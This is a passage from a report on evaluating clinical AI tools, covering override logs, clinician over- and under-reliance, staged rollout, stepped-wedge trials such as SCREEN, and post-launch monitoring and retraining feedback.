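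Evidence on requiring a second person's approval comes from automated drug cabinets rather than prediction models. A pharmacist normally verifies a prescription before a nurse takes the drug, but the nurse can override this step in an emergency. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of these cabinets, found frequent concern that nurses also used the override when nothing was urgent. Queues and other inconveniences may encourage this. A hospital that required a colleague's approval to override a sepsis model could expect staff to work around the requirement in similar ways on a busy night, so the requirement suits decisions that can wait.

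Hospitals can switch a system off in one ward or throughout a hospital, as when the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020. This stops the false alerts, but the hospital also stops recording how clinicians respond to alerts. It can limit that loss by continuing to run the model without showing anyone its output, and logging when the output was hidden.

### What an override log should record

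The log needs at least nine pieces of information, because a reviewer should be able to reconstruct the decision from it months later. The right-hand column gives the closest field for each in MedLog, a proposed standard for logging medical AI.

| Information | Why a reviewer needs it | MedLog field |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An update can change the error rate | Model instance |
| Inputs | Missing or old data can explain an error | Inputs |
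| Output, as displayed | It determines what the clinician could follow or reject | Outputs |
| Whether the clinician saw it | Rejecting advice differs from never noticing it | None of its own |
| Judgement before and after | A change of mind differs from prior agreement | None of its own |
| Action taken | A click may not match the treatment | Outcomes |
| Reason | It can point to a fault in the model | User feedback |
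| Time of each step | The order of events affects who influenced whom | Header, for the model's run |
| Patient's outcome | It helps establish whether the model was right | Outcomes |

Interpreting an override rate requires knowing whether clinicians saw the output. At Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, software generated 51 million alert events in hospital care in the first half of 2023, but 92.7% came from passive alerts or alerts that never appeared on a screen. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined only alerts that interrupted staff, because counting the others as ignored would have made the override rate meaningless.

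The clinician's initial decision is harder to collect. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining the harmful changes as well as the helpful ones. Asking for an initial decision takes time, so a hospital could do it for a random sample of cases.

Knowing the timing of alerts and the patient's outcome can change how a reviewer judges an override. In a Vietnamese pilot of MedLog, a model monitored patients with tetanus through a finger sensor. One patient had five alerts that a clinician dismissed or marked as uncertain, but all five came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Without the later diagnosis and the times, a reviewer might have counted these alerts as false.

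### Logging standards

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, publishes CDS Hooks, a specification for connecting medical record systems to decision support software. The specification lets the software receive reports on what happened to its advice. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* requires each report to state when the user acted and one of two results, "accepted" or "overridden". Neither result describes a clinician who never read the advice. A report of an override can also include a coded reason, a comment or both.

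MedLog is broader. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) modelled it on syslog, a protocol that many kinds of computers use to record events, in *A global log for medical AI*. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts such as confidence estimates, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The software writes the first part of the record when the run begins, so even a failed run leaves a record, and adds outcomes and feedback when they become available.

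Detailed records take up storage and expose sensitive data. MedLog therefore lets hospitals store pointers to the data instead of copies, and keep full detail only for a random sample, high-risk cases or the period after an update. A clinic with few resources can start by recording only the header, model and output, which would document the model's use but not the clinician's response.

The protocol is still at an early stage. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), a notice from one of the research groups behind it, lists four pilots in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam. The largest, in New York, produced 2.9 million records for 791,319 patients, which shows that logging works at scale. The pilots are less informative about reliance, because only the one in Bern, Switzerland, sent a model's alerts to the doctors responsible for care. The New York model predicts missed appointments, a San Diego language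 model fills in quality reports, and the alerts in Vietnam went to a study clinician who wasn't treating the patients.

### The ear-disease study

An experiment on ear disease shows what can be learned from recording a clinician's first answer, an AI's answer and the clinician's final answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 still images of eardrums as chronic otitis media (which the study defined by a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later, the clinicians read the same images in a different order, this time with the AI's answer shown. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images.

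In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. At the second reading, clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were right in 379 (96%). They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (32%).

Neither percentage is a reliance rate, which depends on how often the AI was right when clinicians accepted its answer and when they rejected it. When they accepted its answer, it was right in 379 cases and wrong in 16. When they rejected its answer and were right, it must have been wrong. In another 71 cases they rejected its answer and were wrong, but the AI could have been wrong too, because there were three options. Thirteen clinicians each read the five images that the AI got wrong, which makes 65 wrong outputs in total. Combined with the published counts of changed answers, this total means that both were wrong in between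 two and seven of the 71 cases.

| Second answer, where the first had differed from the AI's | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 379 | 16 |
| Different from the AI's | 64–69 | 35–40 |

In these disagreements, the clinicians rejected about 15% of the AI's correct outputs (under-reliance) and accepted about 30% of its wrong ones (over-reliance), so they could tell right outputs from wrong ones to some extent. Even so, accepting all 499 outputs would have given at least 443 correct diagnoses instead of 412. Over all 1,300 assessments, clinicians were right 64% of the time at first and 90% with the AI's help, compared with 95% for the AI alone.

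The three otology professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, the five senior residents in 84% and the five junior residents in 80%. When they rejected it, the professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, the senior residents in 14 of 30 and the junior residents in 8 of 48. A hospital that tracked only acceptance rates would see little difference between senior and junior residents, even though the juniors' rejections were correct much less often.

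The 499 disagreements also leave out 801 assessments in which the clinician's first answer matched the AI's. In nine of these, both answers were wrong, and so was the clinician's second answer. In another 33, the clinician changed a correct answer to a wrong one at the second reading, even though the AI was also correct. When these assessments are included, under-reliance falls to about 8% and over-reliance rises to as much as 38% (25 of 65). A log of disagreements alone would therefore make clinicians look more sceptical of the AI than they are.

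Yi and colleagues attribute the 33 reversals to ordinary variation between two readings three months apart. The same variation must have moved some answers towards the AI's, so some of the 395 "acceptances" might have happened without the AI. The study counted an answer as accepted if it matched the AI's, but did not record whether the AI had changed the clinician's mind. The clinicians may also have improved over the three months. Recording their judgement just before they saw the AI's answer would have removed most of this doubt.

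This was a reader study, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The clinicians could not see the patient's medical history or move the endoscope for a better view, and they spent a median of three seconds on each image. The researchers also excluded every image on which two experts disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The clinicians gave no reasons for rejecting the AI's answer, so the data show how often they disagreed with it but not why.

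### Why the override rate misleads

Most hospitals have much less information than this, so they rely on the override rate. The largest body of evidence is on alerts about interactions between two drugs. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of such alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. At those rates, 800 overrides could include about 26 inappropriate ones or more than 720.

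*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, includes two from intensive care units. Clinicians overrode about 87% of drug interaction alerts in one and 92% in the other. Reviewers in the first study judged none of the overrides appropriate, while those in the second judged 82% appropriate. Part of this gap may exist because each research team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but they might not have agreed with another study's reviewers.

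The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are often little help. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common ones, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about alert fatigue. A clinician may enter "Will monitor" because two drugs are safe together as long as someone checks the patient's blood, or because it is the quickest way to close the alert. Reviewers can tell these cases apart only if the log also records whether the blood test took place.

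The blood pressure trial had the same weakness. In 650 of the 742 overrides (88%), the doctor's chosen reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible next steps, but the reason doesn't show whether the doctor took them.

An alert can succeed even when doctors usually override it. Although doctors in that trial overrode most alerts, 49.9% of their patients received care in line with the recommendations, compared with 34.6% in the control group, where the software generated alerts but hid them. Their blood pressure also improved significantly more. Samal and colleagues suggest that doctors took in the advice, closed the alert and placed the orders later by another route. An override log would have counted these cases as rejections.

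Low override rates need the same scrutiny. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report a framework that reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, but no clinician made any of these decisions. A language model, Qwen 2.5, produced diagnoses for 6,689 past patients with cardiovascular disease, and a formula decided whether to accept each one:

score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

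Confidence is the language model's rating of its own diagnosis. Similarity measures how closely the diagnosis matches the one the patient's doctors recorded. Length is 1.0 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 otherwise. If the score is below a threshold, the framework counts the diagnosis as overridden.

The weights and threshold depend on the model's clarity rating for its own reasoning. At the highest rating, the weights are 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for length, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis with full confidence, a similarity of only 0.1 and a suitable length scores 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73, so the formula accepts it even though it barely resembles what the doctors wrote. The formula also needs the doctors' diagnosis, so it can't help a doctor who is still looking for one.

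Yu and colleagues reached the lower rate mainly by adjusting the weights and thresholds. A low enough threshold would have brought it to zero. Their results show what share of diagnoses passed, not how many of those were correct, so they don't show that fewer overrides meant better decisions. The researchers plan to compare the formula with physicians' real overrides.

A fall in real overrides would be just as ambiguous. In the invented example from the first section, clinicians override 90 right outputs and 40 wrong ones, and the team makes 850 right decisions in 1,000. Suppose a new display reduces the 130 overrides to 70. If clinicians now override 30 right outputs and the same 40 wrong ones, the team makes 910 right decisions. If they override 70 right outputs and no wrong ones, it makes 830.

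### Outcomes that nobody checks

To tell good overrides from bad ones, a hospital has to know what was wrong with the patient, which it often learns only if the clinician followed the advice. Li and Wang describe this problem for thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. Surgery provides tissue for a definitive diagnosis, but doctors operate only on patients with suspected cancer or another reason for surgery. Researchers call this problem partial verification.

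Suppose a model recommends a biopsy for 1,000 nodules. Doctors accept 750 of the recommendations and find 225 cancers. They reject the other 250, and those patients have no biopsy. If 10 of the 250 nodules are cancerous, the doctors rejected 10 of 235 correct recommendations, and under-reliance is 4%. If 75 are cancerous, they rejected 75 of 300, and under-reliance is 25%. The log is identical in both cases. Treating all 250 as cancer-free would put under-reliance at zero.

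As with sepsis alerts, following an alert can make a diagnosis more likely to be recorded. In the Bern pilot, a model called BEACON warned intensive care doctors of circulatory failure. Staff tested the patient's lactate within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without one. A raised lactate is part of the definition of circulatory failure, so extra tests could confirm cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have ordered the extra tests because they noticed the same deterioration themselves, rather than because of the alarms.

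The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of cases, as in a shadow trial, including those where the clinician rejected the advice. The sample has to be random because staff otherwise tend to examine deaths and complaints, which are unusual. Ideally, the reviewers don't know what the clinician decided.

A hospital could not justify biopsying thyroid nodules merely to complete its log, but it could ask a second specialist to read the scans and could invite the patients back for another scan. If a review of 100 of the 250 rejected nodules eventually found 12 cancers, the best estimate for all 250 would be 30, and under-reliance would be about 12%. With a sample of this size, the true number of cancers could plausibly be from 16 to 50, so under-reliance could be from 7% to 18%.

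Statistical weighting is a cheaper method that gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. Li and Wang warn that it is credible only if the data include the factors that determined who was tested. A doctor's impression of the patient is often one of those factors, but it seldom appears in the data.

The Kenyan evaluation shows how much a case review can add. A simple log would have recorded only whether the clinician's note changed in each of the 1,469 encounters. The physicians who reviewed the encounters found safety concerns in the clinicians' original notes in 547 and judged that the language model had reduced the risk in 118. They also found harmful recommendations that clinicians had adopted, which an override log would have recorded as ordinary acceptances. Follow-up found that none had harmed a patient.

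### Finding faulty alerts

Even without outcome data, a pattern of overrides can help locate a fault in the software. At Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues ranked about 1,500 interruptive alerts by how often hospital staff took no action on them. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff then discussed why staff overrode the alerts. The alert with the most overrides asked staff to verify the medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action in 99% of cases. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert interrupted physicians who opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, but a past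 diagnosis such as depression could trigger it even if the patient had come in for something else. Switching that alert off would be risky, so it is better to correct the rule that triggers it.

A sudden change can be more informative than a high rate. The team looked for alerts whose daily count had at least doubled, then compared sites, departments and types of staff. One alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions, rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The team learned from interviews that the organisation had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and that many of the site's nurses were new and thought responding to the alert was someone else's job. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, in a form that would not interrupt their work.

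The log in that case showed when and where the problem occurred, but people had to work out why. Doctors' comments can shorten the search for a cause. In the blood pressure trial, doctors left 98 comments and used some of them to point out specific errors. For example, one patient had no kidney disease, and another had previously had a dangerous reaction to the recommended type of drug. Reading such comments takes time in a large hospital, and Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used a language model to summarise them.

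The same approach works for prediction models. Doctors in Bern complained that BEACON raised too many alarms just after patients arrived. Alarm records supported the complaint, with 16.5% of all alarms coming in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure as for those who remained stable. The hospital stopped sending doctors alarms from the first hour after a patient's arrival.

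Overrides can't expose a fault that stops a model from raising an alert, because clinicians have nothing to reject. The Bern log, which contained every prediction, including the low ones, revealed such a fault. Among patients who developed circulatory failure within eight hours, BEACON's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Like the pneumonia model, BEACON had partly learned to treat a missing test as a sign of low risk. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect because it excluded periods with missing lactate or blood pressure measurements. A doctor who saw the falling score could have taken it as a sign of recovery.

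## How staged rollout tests the model and its users together

An override log can show how often clinicians follow a model when it is right and when it is wrong, but finding out whether their patients would have fared better without the model takes a comparison with patients whose clinicians work without it. A staged rollout works up to this comparison in steps, starting with so few patients that a fault in the model, or in how staff use it, can do little damage.

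### Four stages after the shadow trial

| Stage | Question | Data | Move on if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few trained users, with close review | Can staff use the output safely in real care? | Every output and decision, time taken, faults, near misses | Reviewers find no serious harm in a preset number of patients, and staff keep using the tool | A wrong output contributes to serious harm, or live data fail repeatedly |
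| One or more units, with a comparison group | Do clinicians decide better with the model? | Over-reliance, under-reliance, time to treatment and workload | Decisions improve, and unnecessary treatment stays below a preset limit | Staff stop answering correct alerts, or unnecessary treatment exceeds the limit |
| Randomised or stepped introduction | Do patients fare better? | Deaths, complications and length of stay in each randomised group | The benefit is large enough to justify the cost and any side effects | An interim analysis crosses a preset limit for harm |
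| General use, with monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Accuracy, alerts, overrides and outcomes for each patient group | There is no later stage, but each new version goes back to a silent test | Results for any group fall below a preset limit |

Each hospital has to set numerical limits for these conditions before the stage begins, and the limit for harm has to allow for chance. If a hospital tests each week's results separately at the usual 5% level, a harmless model has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of triggering at least one false signal of harm in ten weeks. A sensible rule would let a weak signal trigger a pause and a review of cases, but require stronger evidence before the hospital withdraws the model permanently.

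Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, would reserve the trials for new or high-risk models and let a low-risk model that has performed steadily elsewhere go straight from a small feasibility study to monitored use. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery, recommends stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible act, such as cutting a duct.

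### The analogy with drug trials

The idea of testing medical AI in phases, as companies test drugs, goes back at least to *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020). In 2025, You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues turned it into a four-phase plan for health systems: safety, efficacy, effectiveness compared with an existing standard, and monitoring. Clinical Leader (2026) recommends the plan to life sciences organisations, which it says have plenty of AI tools but no structured method for taking them beyond pilot projects.

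Drug researchers distinguish efficacy, which is whether a treatment works under favourable conditions, from effectiveness, which is whether it works in ordinary care. A sepsis model might show efficacy on a well-staffed ward whose nurses volunteered to try it, but be ineffective on a short-staffed ward at night. A shadow trial fits the safety phase because nobody acts on the model's output.

The analogy with drug trials has limits. Unlike a drug, which stays the same molecule throughout its trials, a model may change several times a year as its supplier updates it. A doctor may also learn something from one patient's alert and treat later patients differently, which doesn't happen when one patient is given a drug. Fosset and colleagues add that the plan doesn't specify which effect on patients a tool must show before it moves to the next phase. One hospital could therefore pass a model on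 its AUROC while another required fewer deaths.

### A few users under close review

The first live users find problems that old data can't contain. Fosset and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images and then failed in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections disrupted the nurses' work, and the system rejected images or timed out. A silent test in the same clinics might have shown how many images the system rejected, but only live use could show what nurses do with those patients.

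DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first small studies in which a clinical AI tool affects real decisions. Earlier guidelines covered offline tests and large trials but left out this stage (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). Its 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, came from a consensus process with 151 experts in 18 countries. The items cover four aspects of an early study: whether the tool is useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how it affects the people using it, and what a larger trial would need.

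*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the DECIDE-AI checklist. Researchers who follow it have to describe the intended patients and users, current practice without the tool, and the point in a patient's care where the tool is used. These details let another hospital judge whether a result would carry over. DECIDE-AI sets standards only for the report, so a study can satisfy every item even if the tool failed.

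*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes itself as a DECIDE-AI stage 1 evaluation. It followed SHAKED, a system built on several language models, for four weeks in a large emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients across one unit that had the system and a parallel unit that did not. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and that the researchers found no adverse events.

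These safety results are good, but the study had too few patients to rule out rare harm. If none of n patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n. If half of the 1,138 patients were in the unit with SHAKED, the study could only rule out harm rates above about one in 190. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients.

The doctors used the system for 68% of patients or decisions (Yesil does not specify which) at the start and 30% by the end. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it in the first hour would have a 29% chance in the fifth and a 13% chance in the eighth.

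Yesil blames fatigue, but hours on shift measure fatigue only indirectly. Late in a shift, doctors may also have more patients waiting or a handover to prepare. The fall over four weeks may have a different cause, such as fading novelty. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker with SHAKED, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Low use would also have diluted any real effect.

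A doctor who never opens a tool neither follows nor rejects its advice, so a hospital has to measure use separately from under-reliance. By the conditions in the table, SHAKED passed on safety but failed on continued use. A larger trial of the same design would probably measure how little doctors use the tool. Limiting the tool to radiology consultations might be a better next step, because the odds of use were about three times as high there.

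### Comparing periods and units

The easiest comparison is with the same hospital before it had the tool. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* covers ten years at one hospital and shows how hard before-and-after figures are to interpret. Staff began checking patients by hand for signs of infection in 2007, later interrupted the programme, and introduced electronic screening in 2010.

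| | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 34 | 59 | 95 | 101 | 75 | 100 | 82 | 91 |
| Died in hospital | 50.0% | 32.2% | 37.9% | 29.0% | 26.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% | 24.1% |
| Died within 28 days | 14.7% | 16.9% | 16.8% | 13.8% | 22.6% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 18.8% |

Deaths in hospital fell by more than a third between 2010 and 2015, but they had also fallen between 2006 and 2007, before the hospital had any electronic alerts. Deaths within 28 days show no clear trend. Better treatment, shorter stays or a growing number of mild cases that staff had previously missed could each explain part of the fall in hospital deaths, though a supplier could present it as the effect of the screening.

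A second unit without the tool helps to account for such trends, if the hospital measures both units before and after the rollout. Suppose mortality falls from 10% to 8% in the unit with alerts and from 10% to 9% in the other. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a reduction of one percentage point. This estimate is sound only if mortality would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both units, so a new consultant or a flu outbreak in one of them can bias it.

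### Randomising patients or wards

Randomisation deals with these differences by assigning the tool by chance. The simplest way is to randomise patients, but this can fail when one clinician treats patients in both groups. A doctor who has seen several sepsis alerts may start to order lactate tests earlier for everyone. This effect, called contamination, makes the two groups look more alike than they should.

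Suppose 60% of patients get antibiotics on time without a model and 70% with it. A trial with 80% power would need about 350 patients in each group to detect the difference. If doctors carry over half of the improvement to patients without alerts, the control group rises to 65%. The trial would then need about 1,370 patients in each group and would measure only half of the true effect.

Contamination can also exaggerate a benefit. If nurses answer alerts by taking time away from patients in the control group, those patients get worse care than they would have had in a hospital without the model.

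A cluster trial randomises whole wards, clinics or hospitals, so that most clinicians work either with the tool or without it. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends this design for reducing contamination. It also warns about crossover trials, in which the same clinicians work with and without the AI in turn, because they may retain what they learned from it after they stop using it.

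The price of a cluster trial is size. Patients on one ward share staff and habits, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. For wards of m patients, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) measures how much more alike patients on the same ward are than patients on different wards. With 200 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is about 3. The antibiotics trial would then need about 2,100 patients if it randomised wards, compared with about 2,700 if it randomised patients and tolerated some contamination. With an ICC of 0.02, randomising wards would take more patients, about 3,500, but at either ICC it comes closer to measuring the effect the hospital wants to know about.

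Joshi and colleagues mention micro-randomisation as a faster option for models that change often. The software would randomly show or withhold each alert. However, the same doctor would see some alerts and not others, so contamination would again be a problem.

### How a stepped-wedge trial works

In a stepped-wedge trial, all wards start without the tool and switch to it in a random order until every ward has it. Hospitals like the design because no ward goes without the tool permanently. It also suits hospitals that can only train a few wards at a time.

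The results need careful analysis, because wards have the tool mostly in the later months. In an invented example, two wards each admit 1,000 patients a month during a worsening epidemic. Without alerts, 20 patients per ward would die in the first month, 30 in the second and 40 in the third. Alerts would prevent a fifth of these deaths.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 20 deaths, no alerts | 24 deaths, alerts | 32 deaths, alerts |
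| Ward B | 20 deaths, no alerts | 30 deaths, no alerts | 32 deaths, alerts |

The alerts save lives in every month that a ward has them, but adding up the cells gives 88 deaths among 3,000 patients with alerts and 70 among 3,000 without, which makes the alerts look harmful. Comparing the two wards in the second month, when only one has alerts, shows the benefit. Statisticians therefore estimate the effect after removing whatever changed for all wards from one period to the next.

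### Sepsis alerts on Saudi wards

The SCREEN trial (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) used this design in five Saudi hospitals. Its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes assigning 45 wards to nine groups of five, which were to switch over ten two-month periods. Two wards later dropped out. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and included 60,055 patients, according to Critical Care Reviews.

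SCREEN tested a simple rule rather than a machine-learned model. An alert went off when a patient had at least two of three warning signs, in breathing rate, blood pressure or mental state, within 12 hours. On wards where alerts had been made visible, nurses and doctors saw them with a set of recommended steps. On the other wards the same software ran silently, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered visible alerts with those who triggered silent ones.

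Staff did respond to the alerts. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible and 6.8% when it was hidden. For lactate tests, the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%. The table gives results for all patients, including the majority who never triggered an alert. It uses risk ratios for deaths and blood pressure drugs and odds ratios for the other outcomes. The two kinds of ratio are nearly the same for outcomes this rare.

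| Outcome | Visible alerts | Hidden alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
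| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The raw death rates were nearly equal, but the adjusted risk was 15% lower with visible alerts. As in the invented example, most patients with visible alerts came later, when more patients were seriously ill. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of patients with visible alerts and 5.2% of patients with hidden alerts. Weakened immunity was also more common with visible alerts (22.7% compared with 15.8%).

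The adjustment is reasonable, but the mortality result depends entirely on it. It works best when a change affects all wards alike, and the pandemic affected them differently. Hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, and the researchers had to exclude those periods. They also lengthened two periods from two months to three. Nurses acknowledged 12.2% of alerts in the control group, probably because patients moved between wards. This contamination would tend to hide a benefit.

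Resuscitation calls, dialysis and *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, were more common with visible alerts both before and after adjustment. Accepting the lower adjusted death rate therefore means taking these increases seriously too. Antibiotics plausibly explain the extra infections, since 80.8% of patients with a visible alert started new ones during their stay, compared with 72.2% of those with a hidden alert. It is harder to explain why resuscitation calls rose while deaths fell. A hospital introducing similar alerts would have good reason to track antibiotic use and kidney failure from the first day.

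Staged rollout can also be slow to produce published results. The last ward period ended in July 2021, and HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) dates the online publication to December 2024. That delay matters little for a fixed rule with three inputs, but a supplier could have replaced a machine-learned model several times by then.

### Results of other randomised trials

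Published randomised trials of medical AI mostly report success. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials from January 2018 to November 2023. The main outcome improved significantly in 65 and got significantly worse in one. Fifteen trials found no significant effect, and the other five, which were designed only to show that the AI was no worse than the alternative, showed that it was no worse.

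These results are weaker evidence for risk models than they seem. More than half the trials measured diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many polyps a doctor found, and 37 of the 86 came from gastroenterology. The median trial had 359 patients, and 54 were single-centre trials. Han and colleagues also think some unfavourable trials probably went unpublished. Of the 52 trials that measured how long the work took, AI reduced the time in 18 and increased it in 13.

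The more recent trials described in earlier sections had mixed results. The language model in Kenyan clinics did not significantly reduce treatment failures, while the kidney disease alert in US primary care improved patients' blood pressure. Neither trial used death as its main outcome, and neither tested a model that warns of sudden deterioration, so they provide little evidence about sepsis alerts.

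### Monitoring and withdrawal in general use

A model that has passed a trial can stop helping patients even if it stays accurate, for example because clinicians change their routine and nobody acts on its alerts. Fosset and colleagues therefore separate monitoring of the model from monitoring of patients' outcomes. Tracking the model's accuracy, the number of alerts and shifts in the incoming data gives early warning. Changes in deaths and complications appear later and are harder to interpret, because no comparison group remains once everyone has the tool. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also includes late diagnoses, clinicians' overrides and use outside the intended purpose among the things to monitor.

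Fosset and colleagues use a hypothetical sepsis model to illustrate withdrawal. Three months after launch, its risk estimates become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group only and traces the fault to a change in when staff enter data. Engineers recalibrate the model and run the new version silently for seven days. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one, and the team checks its estimates every week.

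Seven days would be long enough to catch a gross fault like the one in Toronto, where the model flagged every kidney, but too short to measure sensitivity. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a week and sepsis in 3.3% of them would see 33 cases. With that many cases, a sensitivity estimate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. There would be even fewer cases among the over-70s, the group the repair was meant to help.

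Pausing alerts for older patients protects them from false alerts but also removes any correct ones. At the Tufts hospitals, patients over 69 had the highest rate of sepsis as well as most of the false alerts. The hospital needs to tell staff about the pause, or some may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

The response to a warning sign should match its seriousness. Fosset and colleagues would continue monitoring if accuracy drifts within preset limits and outcomes are stable. If accuracy falls in a way that could hurt patients, they would run a new trial, such as a stepped-wedge trial, to measure both the repaired model's accuracy and patients' outcomes. After a major failure, or a change in the definition of the disease, they would suspend the model until a full trial has shown that it works. Few hospitals could afford a full trial every time a guideline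 changes. A cheaper option is a platform trial, which keeps one protocol running and adds each new version of the model as another group.

### When a successful alert looks false

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, correct predictions can look like false alarms. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of results will deteriorate without early treatment. A model gives all 100 patients a 40% risk. This is above the alert threshold of 30%, so they all trigger an alert, and early treatment prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the measured positive predictive value (PPV) is 20%, even though the model correctly estimated the risk without the alert.

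The hospital then retrains the model on these records:

| Version | Learned from | Estimated risk | Alert? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients before any alerts | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | Patients treated after version 1's alerts | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | Patients without alerts under version 2 | 40% | Yes | 20 |

Version 2 is accurate for the records it was trained on but harmful in use, because it stops sending the alerts that had kept the risk low. Version 3 restores those alerts, and the cycle can begin again. The pattern would be less regular in real hospitals, because they usually train on several years of mixed records and alerts rarely prevent half of all cases.

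Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when the orders that follow a sepsis alert help a patient meet the definition of sepsis. Similarly, if staff give up on patients who a model predicts will die, some who might have lived will die, and the predictions will look correct. A hospital therefore cannot interpret a change in measured PPV after launch until it knows how clinicians responded to the predictions.

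One remedy is the hold-out set mentioned earlier, if the hospital chooses its patients at random. In the example, about 40% of untreated patients with the pattern would still deteriorate, showing that version 1 was right. About 90 such patients would be enough to estimate this rate to within ten percentage points. But the same clinicians usually treat everyone, so contamination may also lower the rate in this group. The ethical objection to withholding a useful alert also remains.

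The hospital can also keep version 1 running silently after version 2 replaces it. If version 1 puts a patient's risk at 40% and version 2 puts it at 20%, somebody should find out why before trusting the lower figure. This comparison withholds no alerts from patients beyond those the update already removes. It can't show on its own which version is right, because the same gap would appear if the disease had become less dangerous and version 1 were out of date. Outcomes in patients without alerts would show whether that had happened.

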